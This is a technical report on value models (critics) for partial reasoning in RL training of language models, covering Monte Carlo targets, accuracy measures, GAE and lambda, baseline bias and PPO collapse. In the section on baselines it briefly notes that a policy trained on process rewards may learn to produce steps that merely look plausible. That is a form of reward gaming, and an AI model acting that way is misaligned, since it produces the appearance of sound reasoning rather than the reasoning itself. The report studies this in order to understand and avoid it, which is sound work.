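# Value models for partial reasoning: how they are trained, and when their estimates mislead

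## What a value model estimates and how its accuracy is measured

A language model writes the solution to a mathematics problem one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. A value model is a second trained network that reads the unfinished solution and estimates how likely it is to end in a correct answer. Researchers use these estimates in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model according to the rewards its answers receive. There, the estimates help determine how much each part of an answer contributed to the result. Researchers also use them in search, where a program writes several partial solutions in parallel and uses the estimates to choose which ones to continue. Both uses need accurate estimates, but accuracy has several meanings, and a value model can be accurate in one sense and inaccurate in another.

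### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) sets out the usual way to apply the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning to text. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, which is a partial solution (many papers say "prefix"). The action is the next token. The policy is the language model, or more exactly the probabilities with which it picks each next token. The transition is deterministic, since the new state is the old one with the chosen token added at the end. For mathematics and code, the reward is usually zero at every token until the last, when an automatic checker awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

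The number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the answer, so nearly every partial solution that a value model scores is new to it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can return to an earlier state of a text by feeding the partial text back to the language model and having it continue. Most reinforcement learning environments lack this property.

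### Value depends on the policy

The value of a partial solution s under a policy π is the reward that the policy earns on average when it continues from s:

V(s) = E[R | s, π]

Here R is the final reward and E is the average over the policy's possible continuations. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this average is the probability of success. A value of 0.7 means that seven in ten continuations end correctly.

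Suppose a partial solution correctly turns a word problem into a cubic equation and stops there. A strong policy solves the cubic nine times out of ten, but a weak one makes algebra slips and succeeds only twice in ten. The same correct text therefore has a value of 0.9 under the strong policy and 0.2 under the weak one. The policy can also change which of two partial solutions has the higher value. Suppose another attempt at the same problem has begun a long but easy enumeration of cases, which the weak policy finishes half the time and the strong policy eight times in ten. The weak policy is then more likely to succeed from the enumeration, while the strong policy is still more likely to succeed from the cubic.

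The sampling settings count as part of the policy too. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines value relative to a stated rule for continuing, so changing the sampling temperature (how random each token choice is) can change the value of the same text. The paper also shows that value is the ideal score only for a search that commits to one partial solution and finishes it once. If the search collects many finished answers and then votes, the worth of one more continuation depends on the answers already collected.

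*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the policy matters. It reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated how likely a far weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base, was to succeed from its partial solutions. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, and it fell to 0.129 when the prompt gave the weaker model's size and average success rate and asked GPT-5 to infer its abilities. An eight-billion-parameter critic trained on that policy's actual results reached 0.058 without these hints. The comparison with the critic is imperfect because GPT-5 was not trained for the task, but the gain from the hints alone suggests that GPT-5's error did not come only from a lack of mathematical skill.

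### Correct steps, promising attempts and right answers

A value model estimates whether an attempt at a problem will succeed, which is easily confused with whether a step is correct or whether the finished answer is right. A process reward model scores individual steps, usually for correctness. An outcome reward model scores the complete response, assigning "a single reward to the entire trajectory" (*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, 2025). For mathematics and code, an exact check of the answer is often used instead.

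The answers to the three questions can differ for the same text. A partial solution may consist of valid steps that make no progress toward the answer, so its value is close to zero. A policy that habitually rechecks its arithmetic may correct most of its slips, so a partial solution with a plain error can have a true value of 0.8. A finished answer can also be right because two mistakes cancelled out. Only the question about eventual success depends on which policy writes the rest; a step such as "7 × 8 = 54" is wrong whatever follows it.

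The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines process reward models by step correctness, and acknowledges in a footnote that other papers use the term for models that behave like value functions. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, treats a process reward as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the steps so far, as does *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In this report's terminology, both describe value models. The meaning of step correctness becomes unclear after the first mistake, because a later step may follow validly from an incorrect one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* therefore uses labels that mark only the position of the first error.

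### What PPO does with a critic

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is a reinforcement learning method that trains a value model, called the critic, alongside the policy. In each round, the policy writes a batch of answers and the checker rewards them. The critic scores every position of every answer in a single pass over the text. The program uses the rewards and scores to compute an advantage for each token. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, within a limit on how far one update may move the policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the critic is also updated because its old values no longer describe the changed policy.

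The advantage of a token is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that point. Since a token leads to exactly one new partial solution, its true advantage is the change in value, V(new) − V(old). If a false claim lowers the policy's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1, the claim has an advantage of −0.5. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated these changes on competition problems and found that most reasoning steps make little or no difference to the chance of success. The critic's scores are supposed to show which few steps do matter.

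PPO has no access to true values, so it estimates the advantage. Under the settings common in mathematical training, *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the estimate as the final reward minus the critic's score. In a correct answer, a token receives +0.7 if the critic's score at that point was 0.3, and +0.1 if it was 0.9. With an exact critic, this estimate would equal the true advantage on average. If the critic's score stayed the same throughout an answer, every token in it would receive the same credit, much as in methods without a critic. The best known of these, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same problem.

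Shan and colleagues consider it safer to use values as a baseline than as a process reward. Subtracting a baseline, even a poor one, does not change what the policy maximises on average, whereas a process reward becomes part of the goal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained with a process reward may learn to produce steps that merely look plausible. The argument for baselines holds when the advantage is simply the reward minus the critic's score, but PPO variants that build the advantage from several critic scores are more exposed to critic errors.

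### Monte Carlo values and their noise

The standard reference for checking a value model is the Monte Carlo value. The experimenter fixes a partial solution, has the same policy continue from it K times, and takes the fraction of continuations that succeed. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. If V is the true probability of success, the estimate's variance is V(1 − V)/K. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically is from V.

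| True value | K = 1 | K = 9 | K = 128 | K = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The K = 1 column corresponds to ordinary PPO training, where each partial solution has one observed outcome. Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine continuations when they replaced the critic with Monte Carlo values during training, and 256 when they needed reference values for judging a critic. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, began with 128 and added 64 at a time up to 256, stopping early once the 95% confidence interval was within 0.04 either side. For partial solutions with values near 0.5, the interval still extends about 0.06 each way at 256 continuations, so the rule mostly saves computation when the value is near 0 or 1.

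The difference between two estimated values is noisier than either estimate alone because both contain error. For two partial solutions with values near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06 with 128 continuations each and 0.24 with nine each. Many real steps change the value by less. More sampling reduces the error but takes a lot of compute. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) needed 5.9 million continuations in *TPPO* to test two critics at five points in training on just 64 problems.

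### Measures of accuracy

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the critic's estimate and a reference value. When the reference is a Monte Carlo value from 256 continuations, sampling noise adds at most about 0.001 to the error. A single outcome is a much noisier reference. Even if an estimate of 0.5 is exactly right, its squared error is 0.25 because the outcome is either 0 or 1. Value loss, the error that training minimises, is usually measured against single outcomes, in which case it cannot reach zero while outcomes remain uncertain.

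Squared error also combines error in the average level of a response with error in the changes within it, and Li and colleagues separate the two mathematically. Suppose a response's true value falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A critic that outputs 0.7 and then 0.5 has the same squared error, 0.01, as one that outputs 0.5 both times, even though only the first captures the fall. A related measure, the share of estimates within 0.05 of the reference, also fails to separate these errors, and it is affected by noise in the reference. When the true value is near 0.5 and the reference is estimated from 256 continuations, even a perfect critic would fall outside that range more than one time in ten.

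Explained variance asks how much of the variation in outcomes the estimates account for:

explained variance = 1 − Var(R − V̂) / Var(R)

where V̂ is the critic's estimate. A constant guess scores zero, and a negative result means that the critic does worse than a constant. *Le Critique* (2026) describes a value of one as perfect prediction, but Pan and colleagues' analysis in *EVPO* shows that chance in the outcomes keeps even an exact critic below that. If half the partial solutions have a true value of 0.8 and half 0.2, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.16 is pure luck, and the exact critic scores only 0.36. The measure is therefore hard to compare across tasks. It also ignores any constant bias, and in a batch that mixes easy and hard problems a critic can do well by telling the problems apart, with no information about the steps.

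Studies differ on how much explained variance reveals about ranking. Kazemnejad and colleagues recorded values of 0.7 to 0.9 for critics that were poor at choosing between next steps. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), explained variance was above 0.95 after the policy's reward had collapsed. But *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98, across nine checkpoints, between explained variance and within-problem AUC, which is the probability that a critic scores a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same problem. These findings are compatible, since ranking whole attempts may be much easier than ranking steps that share the same beginning. Good ranking also does not make the scores usable as probabilities. In *Unlocking the Critic*, another hundred training steps improved the overall AUC, but the precision of a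 fixed cut-off, meaning the share of its selections that were correct, fell from 0.80 to 0.54.

Hariri and colleagues argue that, for search, ranking competing partial solutions to the same problem correctly often matters more than the absolute accuracy of their scores. Top-choice accuracy tests this ranking directly. The experimenter samples several next steps from one partial solution and counts how often the step the critic scores highest also has the highest Monte Carlo value. Kazemnejad and colleagues used five candidates, where guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Shan and colleagues used two, four and eight, where it succeeds 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the time, so results with different numbers of candidates are not directly comparable. The measure treats a choice whose value is 0.01 below the best the same as one 0.9 below it. When the candidates' values are nearly equal, sampling noise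 determines which one counts as best.

Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the critic puts in the right order. Its chance level is always 50%, but near-ties are a problem for this measure too. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) shows how misleading the score can be as a result. A critic for an agent acting in an environment ordered only 57% of 195 pairs correctly, but it got 11 of the 12 pairs right where one candidate succeeded in all three test continuations and the other in none. With so few continuations per candidate, some of the "wrong" orderings were probably errors in the reference ordering. Letting the critic choose among four candidate actions raised the agent's success rate to 70.4%, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote over the same four.

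Sign accuracy measures how often a critic's score moves in the right direction within a single answer. Wang and colleagues take Monte Carlo values at nine points, from 10% to 90% of the way through a response, and check whether the critic's score rises or falls between neighbouring points when the Monte Carlo value does. In one of their examples, the policy follows a correct line with the false claim that "The only solution is x=0", and the Monte Carlo value drops by 0.992 while the critic's score rises by 0.036. To limit the effect of noise, they also report results for only those changes larger than one standard error. This filter is mild, because when the true value has not changed, chance alone produces a change of that size about a third of the time, and it is equally likely to be a rise or a fall. Sign accuracy also misses rises and falls that cancel out between two points, and it ignores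 the size of a change, so a critic whose score fell by 0.001 when the Monte Carlo value fell by 0.992 would count as correct.

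## How value models are trained and how their errors reach the policy

A value model is usually a language model with a different last layer. Instead of turning the network's internal representation of the text into a score for every possible next token, the new layer, called a scalar head, outputs a single number. The output at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so a critic can score every position in an answer in one pass.

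Training needs a target for each partial solution. Nobody knows the true values, so researchers use substitutes that they can observe or calculate. These substitutes differ in noise and in the resources they require, and some measure something other than value.

### The network and its loss

Kazemnejad and colleagues explain that the critic in PPO often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned policy, or of a reward model if one is available. It therefore starts with what the policy learned about mathematics. But a new scalar head has random weights, so its first estimates are uninformative. Value pretraining addresses this problem.

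The value model can be a different size from the policy. *LiteSearch* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) used Llama3-8B with a new head that outputs a number between 0 and 1, even when the larger Mixtral-8×7B wrote the solutions. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) attached the head to the policy. This takes fewer computing resources than a second network, but any training of the shared layers to improve the value estimates also changes the policy. With two networks, the value model affects the policy only through the advantages. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the program treats those advantages as fixed numbers, so updating the policy does not change the value model either.

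The usual loss is the squared difference between the estimate v and its target. The main alternative is cross-entropy, which for a target y is

−y log v − (1 − y) log(1 − v)

Expected cross-entropy and expected squared error are both lowest when the estimate v equals the true probability of success V. The two losses penalize confident mistakes differently. If a solution succeeds after an estimate of 0.01, the squared error is 0.98 and the cross-entropy is 4.6. Lowering the estimate to 0.001 barely changes the squared error but raises the cross-entropy to 6.9.

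Cross-entropy also makes it possible to train a value model without a scalar head. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) used two special tokens as labels, one for steps with potential and one for steps without. They could then use ordinary language-model training and take the probability of the "has potential" token as the score.

### One outcome copied to every position

The easiest training target to obtain is whether the full solution containing the partial one reaches the correct final answer. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a model write several solutions to each training question and checked the final answers. They labeled every step of a solution 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. A correct first step is therefore labeled 0 if a later mistake makes the final answer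 wrong.

These labels are noisy but right on average. Yu and colleagues prove that the estimate that minimizes squared error for a partial solution is the fraction of sampled solutions beginning with it that end correctly. If ten solutions share an opening and seven of them succeed, the best estimate for that opening is 0.7. With more samples, this fraction approaches the opening's value under the policy that generated the solutions.

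In practice, two solutions to the same question usually diverge within a few words, so most partial solutions occur only once in the data, and the fraction in the proof is 0 or 1. The network can still learn intermediate values because it gives similar outputs for similar texts, and so in effect averages the outcomes of many related partial solutions. But a large network that sees the same data many times can instead memorise which answers succeeded. *LiteSearch* used the same kind of labels, with eight solutions per question, and made only one pass through the data. It set aside 5% of the training examples to choose which version of the value model to keep.

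Single outcomes can be enough to train a value model for short problems. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers to make 24. Yu and colleagues report that their model solved 11% of these puzzles when it always chose the most probable next token, and 78.7% when the value model selected among 20 partial solutions at each step.

### Several continuations from each step

Averaging several continuations gives a less noisy target but takes more compute. *Math-Shepherd* uses a second model, called the completer, to finish each partial solution N times. Its soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, which is the Monte Carlo value under the completer. Its hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches it and 0 otherwise. The paper uses eight continuations per step, so a six-step solution requires about 48.

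The hard label records whether at least one of N continuations succeeds, so it does not estimate value. If each continuation succeeds with probability V, the label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − V)^N. With eight continuations, a partial solution with a value of 0.1 receives the label 1 in 57% of cases, and one with a value of 0.3 in 94%. A model trained on these labels would learn these probabilities and so would hardly distinguish a value of 0.3 from one of 0.9.

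The researchers compared their labels with human judgements of 160 steps. Hard labels from four continuations agreed with the humans 86% of the time, but agreement fell as they added continuations, because more wrong steps received a good label. Soft labels instead moved closer to the human judgements. Value models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well at choosing between finished solutions, so they used hard labels for convenience. That test gives little evidence about partial solutions, where the difference between 0.3 and 0.9 matters most.

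The choice of completer also affects what the label means. In the *Math-Shepherd* tests, larger completers produced labels closer to the human judgements, which helps in detecting incorrect steps. To estimate value, however, the completer should be the policy that will finish the solution. A stronger completer gives labels that are too high for a weak policy, as in the earlier example of the cubic equation.

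### Averages from a search tree

Monte Carlo tree search can produce targets for many related partial solutions at once. The search builds a tree in which each branch adds a step. It repeatedly follows a path through the tree, favouring branches that look promising or that it has rarely visited, then adds new steps and passes the results back to the earlier steps.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a value model on such results in *CPL*. Their search checked finished solutions against the known answer and scored unfinished ones with the current value model. Each earlier partial solution then received the average value of its branches, weighted by visit count. They trained the value model to predict these averages with a squared-error loss, and used the improved model to guide the next round of search. The value model's head was random at first, so they ran 200 searches per problem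 in the first round and 100 in the second. The extra searches were meant to make real outcomes outweigh the meaningless early estimates.

Weighting step values by search visits shifts the value model's training target. Suppose the policy chooses equally often between two next steps with values of 0.9 and 0.1, so the current partial solution has a value of 0.5. If the search makes 80 of its 100 visits to the better step, the weighted average is 0.74. This may be a reasonable estimate for a policy assisted by the same search, but it is too high for the policy working alone.

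*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) defines value strictly under a fixed policy and pairs each value model with the policy that generated its training data. Math-Shepherd's soft label is the special case of this definition in which the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, chose a different target, which combines correctness with progress. The score begins at zero. After step k it becomes

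score(k) = max(score(k − 1) + w, 0), where w = ±(1 − score(k − 1)) / (m + 1)

Here m is the number of steps still needed to reach the answer. The sign is positive if the step can lead to a correct answer in the search tree and negative if it cannot. Along a correct solution with K steps, the score at step k is k/K. The first step of a correct ten-step solution therefore has a target of 0.1, even if the policy always finishes the problem correctly from there.

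In the paper's example, a solution scores 0.67 after two of three steps, but the next step contains a calculation error. The error lowers the target to 0.50, still higher than the 0.33 for a correct first step. Such scores can help compare alternatives at the same depth, but they are not probabilities of success.

The paper's main accuracy figure measures agreement with the constructed score. On 14,000 test examples, 69.3% of the initial value model's estimates fell within 0.1 of their targets, which Zhang and colleagues regard as reliable in most situations. Some of the targets were themselves uncertain, because for the science questions the team had a weak model write alternative steps and assumed that all of them were wrong. The 0.1 tolerance is also wide compared with the difference between targets for correct and wrong steps. After four correct steps of a ten-step solution, the formula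 gives a correct fifth step a target of 0.50 and a wrong one 0.31, so an estimate of 0.41 would count as accurate for either.

### Temporal-difference targets and GAE

A critic can also learn from its own later estimates, which is called bootstrapping. The simplest temporal-difference target for a partial solution is the critic's estimate one token later, or the reward if the answer ends there. This target is less noisy than a single outcome because the later estimate reflects many answers from earlier in training, but it contains that estimate's errors.

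Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed the method that PPO normally uses to combine estimates with rewards. They tested it on simulated walking robots. Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, starts from the temporal-difference error at each token t:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV̂(t + 1) − V̂(t)

Here V̂(t) is the critic's estimate before the token, r(t) is the reward for the token and γ is a discount on later rewards. Work on mathematics usually sets γ to 1, which means no discount. The advantage is a weighted sum of the current and later errors:

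Â(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t + 1) + (γλ)² δ(t + 2) + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the immediate change in the critic's estimate counts. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, all the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the final reward minus V̂(t).

Suppose a critic's estimates before the last three tokens of a correct answer are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, and the final reward is 1. The three temporal-difference errors are then 0.1, −0.4 and 0.8. The middle token, after which the estimate fell from 0.6 to 0.2, receives an advantage of −0.4 at λ = 0, zero at λ = 0.5 and +0.4 at λ = 1. With the same answer and critic, training can therefore make this token less or more probable, depending on λ.

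Rearranging the sum shows what λ controls. If n tokens remain, including the current one, and γ = 1, then

Â(t) = −V̂(t) + (1 − λ)[V̂(t + 1) + λV̂(t + 2) + … + λⁿ⁻²V̂(t + n − 1)] + λⁿ⁻¹R

The actual reward R has a weight of λⁿ⁻¹, and the critic's later estimates receive the remaining weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models, which gives a reward 100 tokens away a weight of only 0.006. For the first token of an 8,192-token answer, the weight is 0.0003 with λ = 0.999 and 0.44 with λ = 0.9999. Even with λ close to 1, training may therefore rely almost entirely on the critic.

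Adding V̂(t) to the advantage gives the λ-return, which can serve as the critic's training target. *Le Critique* notes that the λ for this target can differ from the λ for the policy's advantages. Both are 1 in its experiments, so the critic learns only from final outcomes.

### What a plateau in the loss can show

Suppose that the target is a single outcome R, which is 1 with probability V and 0 otherwise. The difference between the estimate and the outcome has two parts:

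v − R = (v − V) + (V − R)

The second part is pure chance and averages zero. Squaring both sides and taking the average therefore removes the cross term:

E[(v − R)²] = (v − V)² + V(1 − V)

The first term is the squared estimation error. The second is the variance of the outcome, which no model can remove. If half the partial solutions have a value of 0.9 and half 0.1, this variance is 0.09 for each one, so even a perfect model has an expected loss of 0.09.

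| True values | Estimates | Outcome variance | Squared estimation error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | Exact | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.5 for all | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| All 0.5 | Exact | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A loss that settles at 0.25 can thus come from a perfect model or from one that has learned nothing about the differences between partial solutions. The plateau shows only that training has stopped reducing the loss on the current data, not how much of that loss is model error.

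The value loss can also fall without any improvement in the critic. If the policy improves until partial solutions that used to succeed half the time succeed nine times in ten, the outcome variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, which can lower the loss.

The same effect occurs within an answer. The current value is the average of the values that may follow, and as these spread out toward 0 and 1, the average outcome variance falls or stays the same. If a value of 0.5 becomes either 0.9 or 0.1, for example, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. *LiteSearch* found that its model's mean squared error against final outcomes fell from 0.21 to 0.14 over the steps of a solution, and interpreted this as more reliable estimates at later steps. However, some fall would be expected even if the estimation error stayed constant. The mix of problems also changes between steps, since only longer solutions have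 late steps.

An experimenter can estimate the irreducible part by sampling two continuations from each of many partial solutions. The two outcomes disagree with probability 2V(1 − V), so half the disagreement rate estimates the outcome variance. In the example with values of 0.9 and 0.1, 18% of pairs would disagree, which gives the correct variance of 0.09. Subtracting this variance from the loss on fresh outcomes leaves the squared estimation error. The loss on outcomes the model has already seen is unsuitable because memorisation can push it below 0.09.

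The subtraction requires a lot of data. For the perfect model in the example, the squared error of a single prediction has a standard deviation of 0.24. With 1,000 independent answers, the average loss is uncertain by about 0.008, nearly as much as the gap between 0.09 and 0.10 in the table. Scoring more positions in the same answers adds much less information than scoring new answers, because all positions in an answer share one outcome. The gap matters because a squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is larger than the effect of most reasoning steps.

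Losses for different kinds of target are not comparable. Using the average of eight continuations as the target lowers the perfect model's loss from 0.09 to 0.011 because the target contains less noise. Losses on bootstrapped targets are even more misleading. At λ = 0, a critic that outputs 0.5 everywhere matches its target exactly at every position except the last, so its average loss over a long answer is close to zero.

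### When a value error biases the policy

The policy gradient is the average, over many sampled tokens, of each token's advantage multiplied by the change in the policy's weights that would make the token more probable. An error in the critic can make this average noisier, or it can shift the average, which is called bias. More samples reduce noise but do not correct bias. Schulman and colleagues therefore consider bias more harmful, since it can lead training to a poor policy however much data is available.

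At λ = 1, the critic's estimate is only a baseline subtracted from the reward. Write b(s) for the estimate at partial solution s and π(a | s) for the probability of token a. The baseline's average contribution to the gradient is

b(s) Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) ∇Σ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible tokens always add up to 1, so raising some lowers others, and the contributions of a common baseline b(s) cancel. This holds however inaccurate b(s) is, provided that it does not depend on which token the policy is about to choose. *Le Critique* explains that the critic's input for a token therefore may not include later parts of the same answer or the answer's reward.

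A small example shows both effects. Suppose that a policy chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability, and that A leads to success 80% of the time and B 40%. Let one parameter, the log-odds of choosing A, control the choice. Its gradient contribution is half the advantage when the policy chooses A, and minus half the advantage when it chooses B. The average is

½ × ½ × (0.8 − b) − ½ × ½ × (0.4 − b) = 0.1

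The baseline b has disappeared, but it still affects the noise. With the correct baseline of 0.6, the variance of a single sample is 0.05. With a baseline of 0, it is 0.14, so an equally precise update requires almost three times as many samples.

At λ = 0, the critic's estimates for A and B replace the actual rewards, and the average update becomes a quarter of the difference between them. If both estimates are exact, every sample gives an update of 0.1, with no noise. This reduction in noise is the reason to lower λ. But if the critic scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.7, the average update is −0.05, and the policy learns to prefer the worse token. Errors are harmful when they differ between the alternatives. If the critic overestimates both A and B by 0.1, the difference between them is unchanged, and so is the average update.

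Intermediate values of λ mix the two cases. Suppose the critic keeps its mistaken scores of 0.5 and 0.7 until the end of the answer. At λ = 0.95, the average update points the wrong way if the answer continues for 22 or more tokens after the choice. At λ = 0.9999, the answer would have to continue for about 11,000 tokens for this to happen.

Worst-case formulas can obscure the distinction between an error in the advantage and an error in the gradient. *SeeUPO* (2026) bounds the bias of a GAE advantage by the critic's largest error multiplied by

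(1 + γ − 2γλ) / (1 − γλ)

With γ below 1, this factor approaches 1 rather than 0 as λ approaches 1. Subtracting a wrong baseline still makes the individual advantage wrong, although the error cancels in the average gradient. With γ = 1, the usual choice for mathematics, the factor is 2 for every λ below 1, so the bound can't be used to tell which λ is safer, even though the weight on the actual reward varies greatly with λ.

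The same distinction applies to GRPO and its group-average baseline. *GRPO-λ* (2025) analyses the bias from using the original problem's value for later partial solutions. This substitution makes the value estimate wrong at later positions, but it does not by itself bias the gradient. GRPO also includes each answer's own reward in the average, which breaks the condition on the baseline. *Le Critique* shows that this only multiplies every advantage by (K − 1)/K for a group of K answers, or by 7/8 for a group of eight.

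Noise in value estimates is also less harmful than systematic error. Kazemnejad and colleagues calculate advantages from the change between two Monte Carlo values, which is the λ = 0 formula with sampled averages in place of a critic. They note that the policy gradient is unbiased even with one continuation per partial solution, because the errors average out over repeated samples. A critic makes the same error each time it scores a given partial solution, so its error does not average out.

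The guarantee at λ = 1 is exact for the plain policy gradient, but PPO modifies that gradient. It updates the policy several times on the same batch and stops changing a token's probability once it has moved too far in the direction set by the sign of the token's advantage. A baseline error can reverse that sign. In a correct answer, the advantage is positive as long as the estimate is below 1. But some critics can output any number, and an estimate of 1.1 makes the advantage negative, so PPO applies its limit in the opposite direction. This doesn't affect the first update on a batch, because no probability has moved yet, but the baseline can change the average of later updates.

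## Errors in early training and what value pretraining corrects

A critic is least accurate when reinforcement learning begins, because it has seen few or no outcomes of the policy's answers. The policy has usually learned a good deal by then, and bad updates can undo that learning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes such a failure at ByteDance and traces it to the critic.

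### How a reward model misleads PPO

Yuan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, as the policy. They first fine-tuned it on a few dozen examples with long reasoning written out before the answer. They then trained it with PPO, mainly on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. As is usual in chatbot training, they set λ to 0.95 and started the critic as a copy of a reward model. Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy on the test problems fell.

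The checker scores only the final answer and gives no bonus for short responses, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages. On average, tokens near the start of a response had higher advantages than later ones. This happens because a reward model is trained to score only the last token of a finished response. It tends to give lower scores at earlier tokens because the text is incomplete. When it is used as a critic, its scores therefore rise along the response even if the policy's chance of success stays the same.

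Suppose the true value is constant but the critic's score rises by 0.001 per token. Every temporal-difference error is 0.001 too high. The advantage is the sum of these errors, weighted by 1, 0.95, 0.95² and so on. Far from the end of the answer, the weights sum to 20, so each token receives a false bonus of 0.020. Ten tokens from the end, they sum to about 8, and the bonus is 0.008. These figures leave out the final term, which compares the reward with the critic's last score.

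Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy comes to favour early tokens and therefore writes shorter answers. This argument has a gap, because a bonus that is the same for every possible token at a position cancels out of the average update, like any other baseline error. Answers will shorten only if the critic's error favours stopping over continuing.

For example, suppose the policy can either end its answer now or reason for several hundred more tokens, and would succeed half the time either way. With rewards of 0 and 1, the true value is 0.5. The critic's score is 0.3 at this point and would rise by 0.001 per token to 0.5 if the policy continued. If the policy stops, the reward arrives at once, and the average advantage is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If it continues, the average advantage is only 0.02, because a λ of 0.95 gives almost no weight to anything more than a hundred tokens away. Training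 therefore makes stopping more probable, although it is no better than continuing. With λ = 1, both choices would have an average advantage of 0.2, and training would not favor stopping.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a later ByteDance paper, describes behaviour that fits this explanation. In its plain PPO run, the responses became drastically shorter and the policy ended up answering questions directly, without reasoning.

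### Randomly initialised heads

If the critic instead starts as a copy of the policy with a new scalar head, its first scores are arbitrary. They may drift up or down along an answer, with no built-in tendency toward either, so they do not consistently favour short answers. These scores push the policy toward an arbitrary set of tokens when λ is low, but only add noise when λ = 1.

The noise can be severe. *T1* (2026) describes training an agent to work in a computer terminal, with λ = 1. At this setting, the advantage is the reward minus the critic's score. Without a warm-up, the critic's explained variance began at −33.6, which means the advantage had about 35 times the variance of the reward itself. The critic had greatly increased the noise it was meant to reduce. Explained variance was negative at 30 of the 58 logged steps in this run. After a warm-up, it was never negative and levelled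 off between 0.71 and 0.86.

Some of the initial error comes from the size of the head's random starting weights. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several sizes on a 35-billion-parameter model whose head has 2,048 weights. If the numbers entering the head are each about 1 in size, random weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 give scores that typically lie about 0.45 from zero. A standard deviation of 1/2,049 reduces that distance to about 0.02. The smaller weights lowered the average loss over the first 20 updates from 0.72 to 0.45. By the end of pretraining the gap was much smaller, 0.21 against 0.24, and starting with all weights at zero worked nearly as well as the best setting.

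A new head also affects how the rest of the critic learns. The gradient for the head's weights is e × h, where e is the error of the score and h is the internal representation that enters the head. The gradient passed back to the rest of the network is e × w, where w is the head's weights. Because w is tiny at first, the head accounted for over 99% of the squared size of the gradient in the first ten updates. Many training programs scale down the whole update when its gradient exceeds a limit, so a large gradient in the head also shrinks the changes to the rest of the network. Shen and colleagues raised the limit from 1 to 10, which reduced the share of scaled-down updates from 99.7% to 12.5%. The final loss was 0.20 in both cases, however, so this measurement shows no gain in accuracy.

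The risk is greater if the critic and the policy share a network, because early critic updates change the policy directly. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports such a case for a model learning to use search tools. Without a critic warm-up, the policy scored about nine points lower on HotpotQA, a test of questions that require facts from several documents. The critic's calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, was 0.238, and its predictions hardly varied with the true chance of success. A warm-up on randomly chosen data reduced the error to 0.137, and a warm-up on a selected mix reduced it to 0.043.

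### How the reward signal fades

In long answers, the critic corrects a bad starting point slowly if its own training targets also use a λ of 0.95. A hundred tokens from the end, the actual reward then has a weight of only 0.95^100, or about 0.006. Nearly all of the target consists of the critic's own later scores, which contain the same false rise.

On average, such a target extends about 20 tokens ahead. Each round of fitting the critic to its targets therefore carries information about the outcome back roughly 20 tokens, so crossing an 8,000-token answer would take about 400 rounds. A real network may need fewer, because training it at one position also changes its scores at others.

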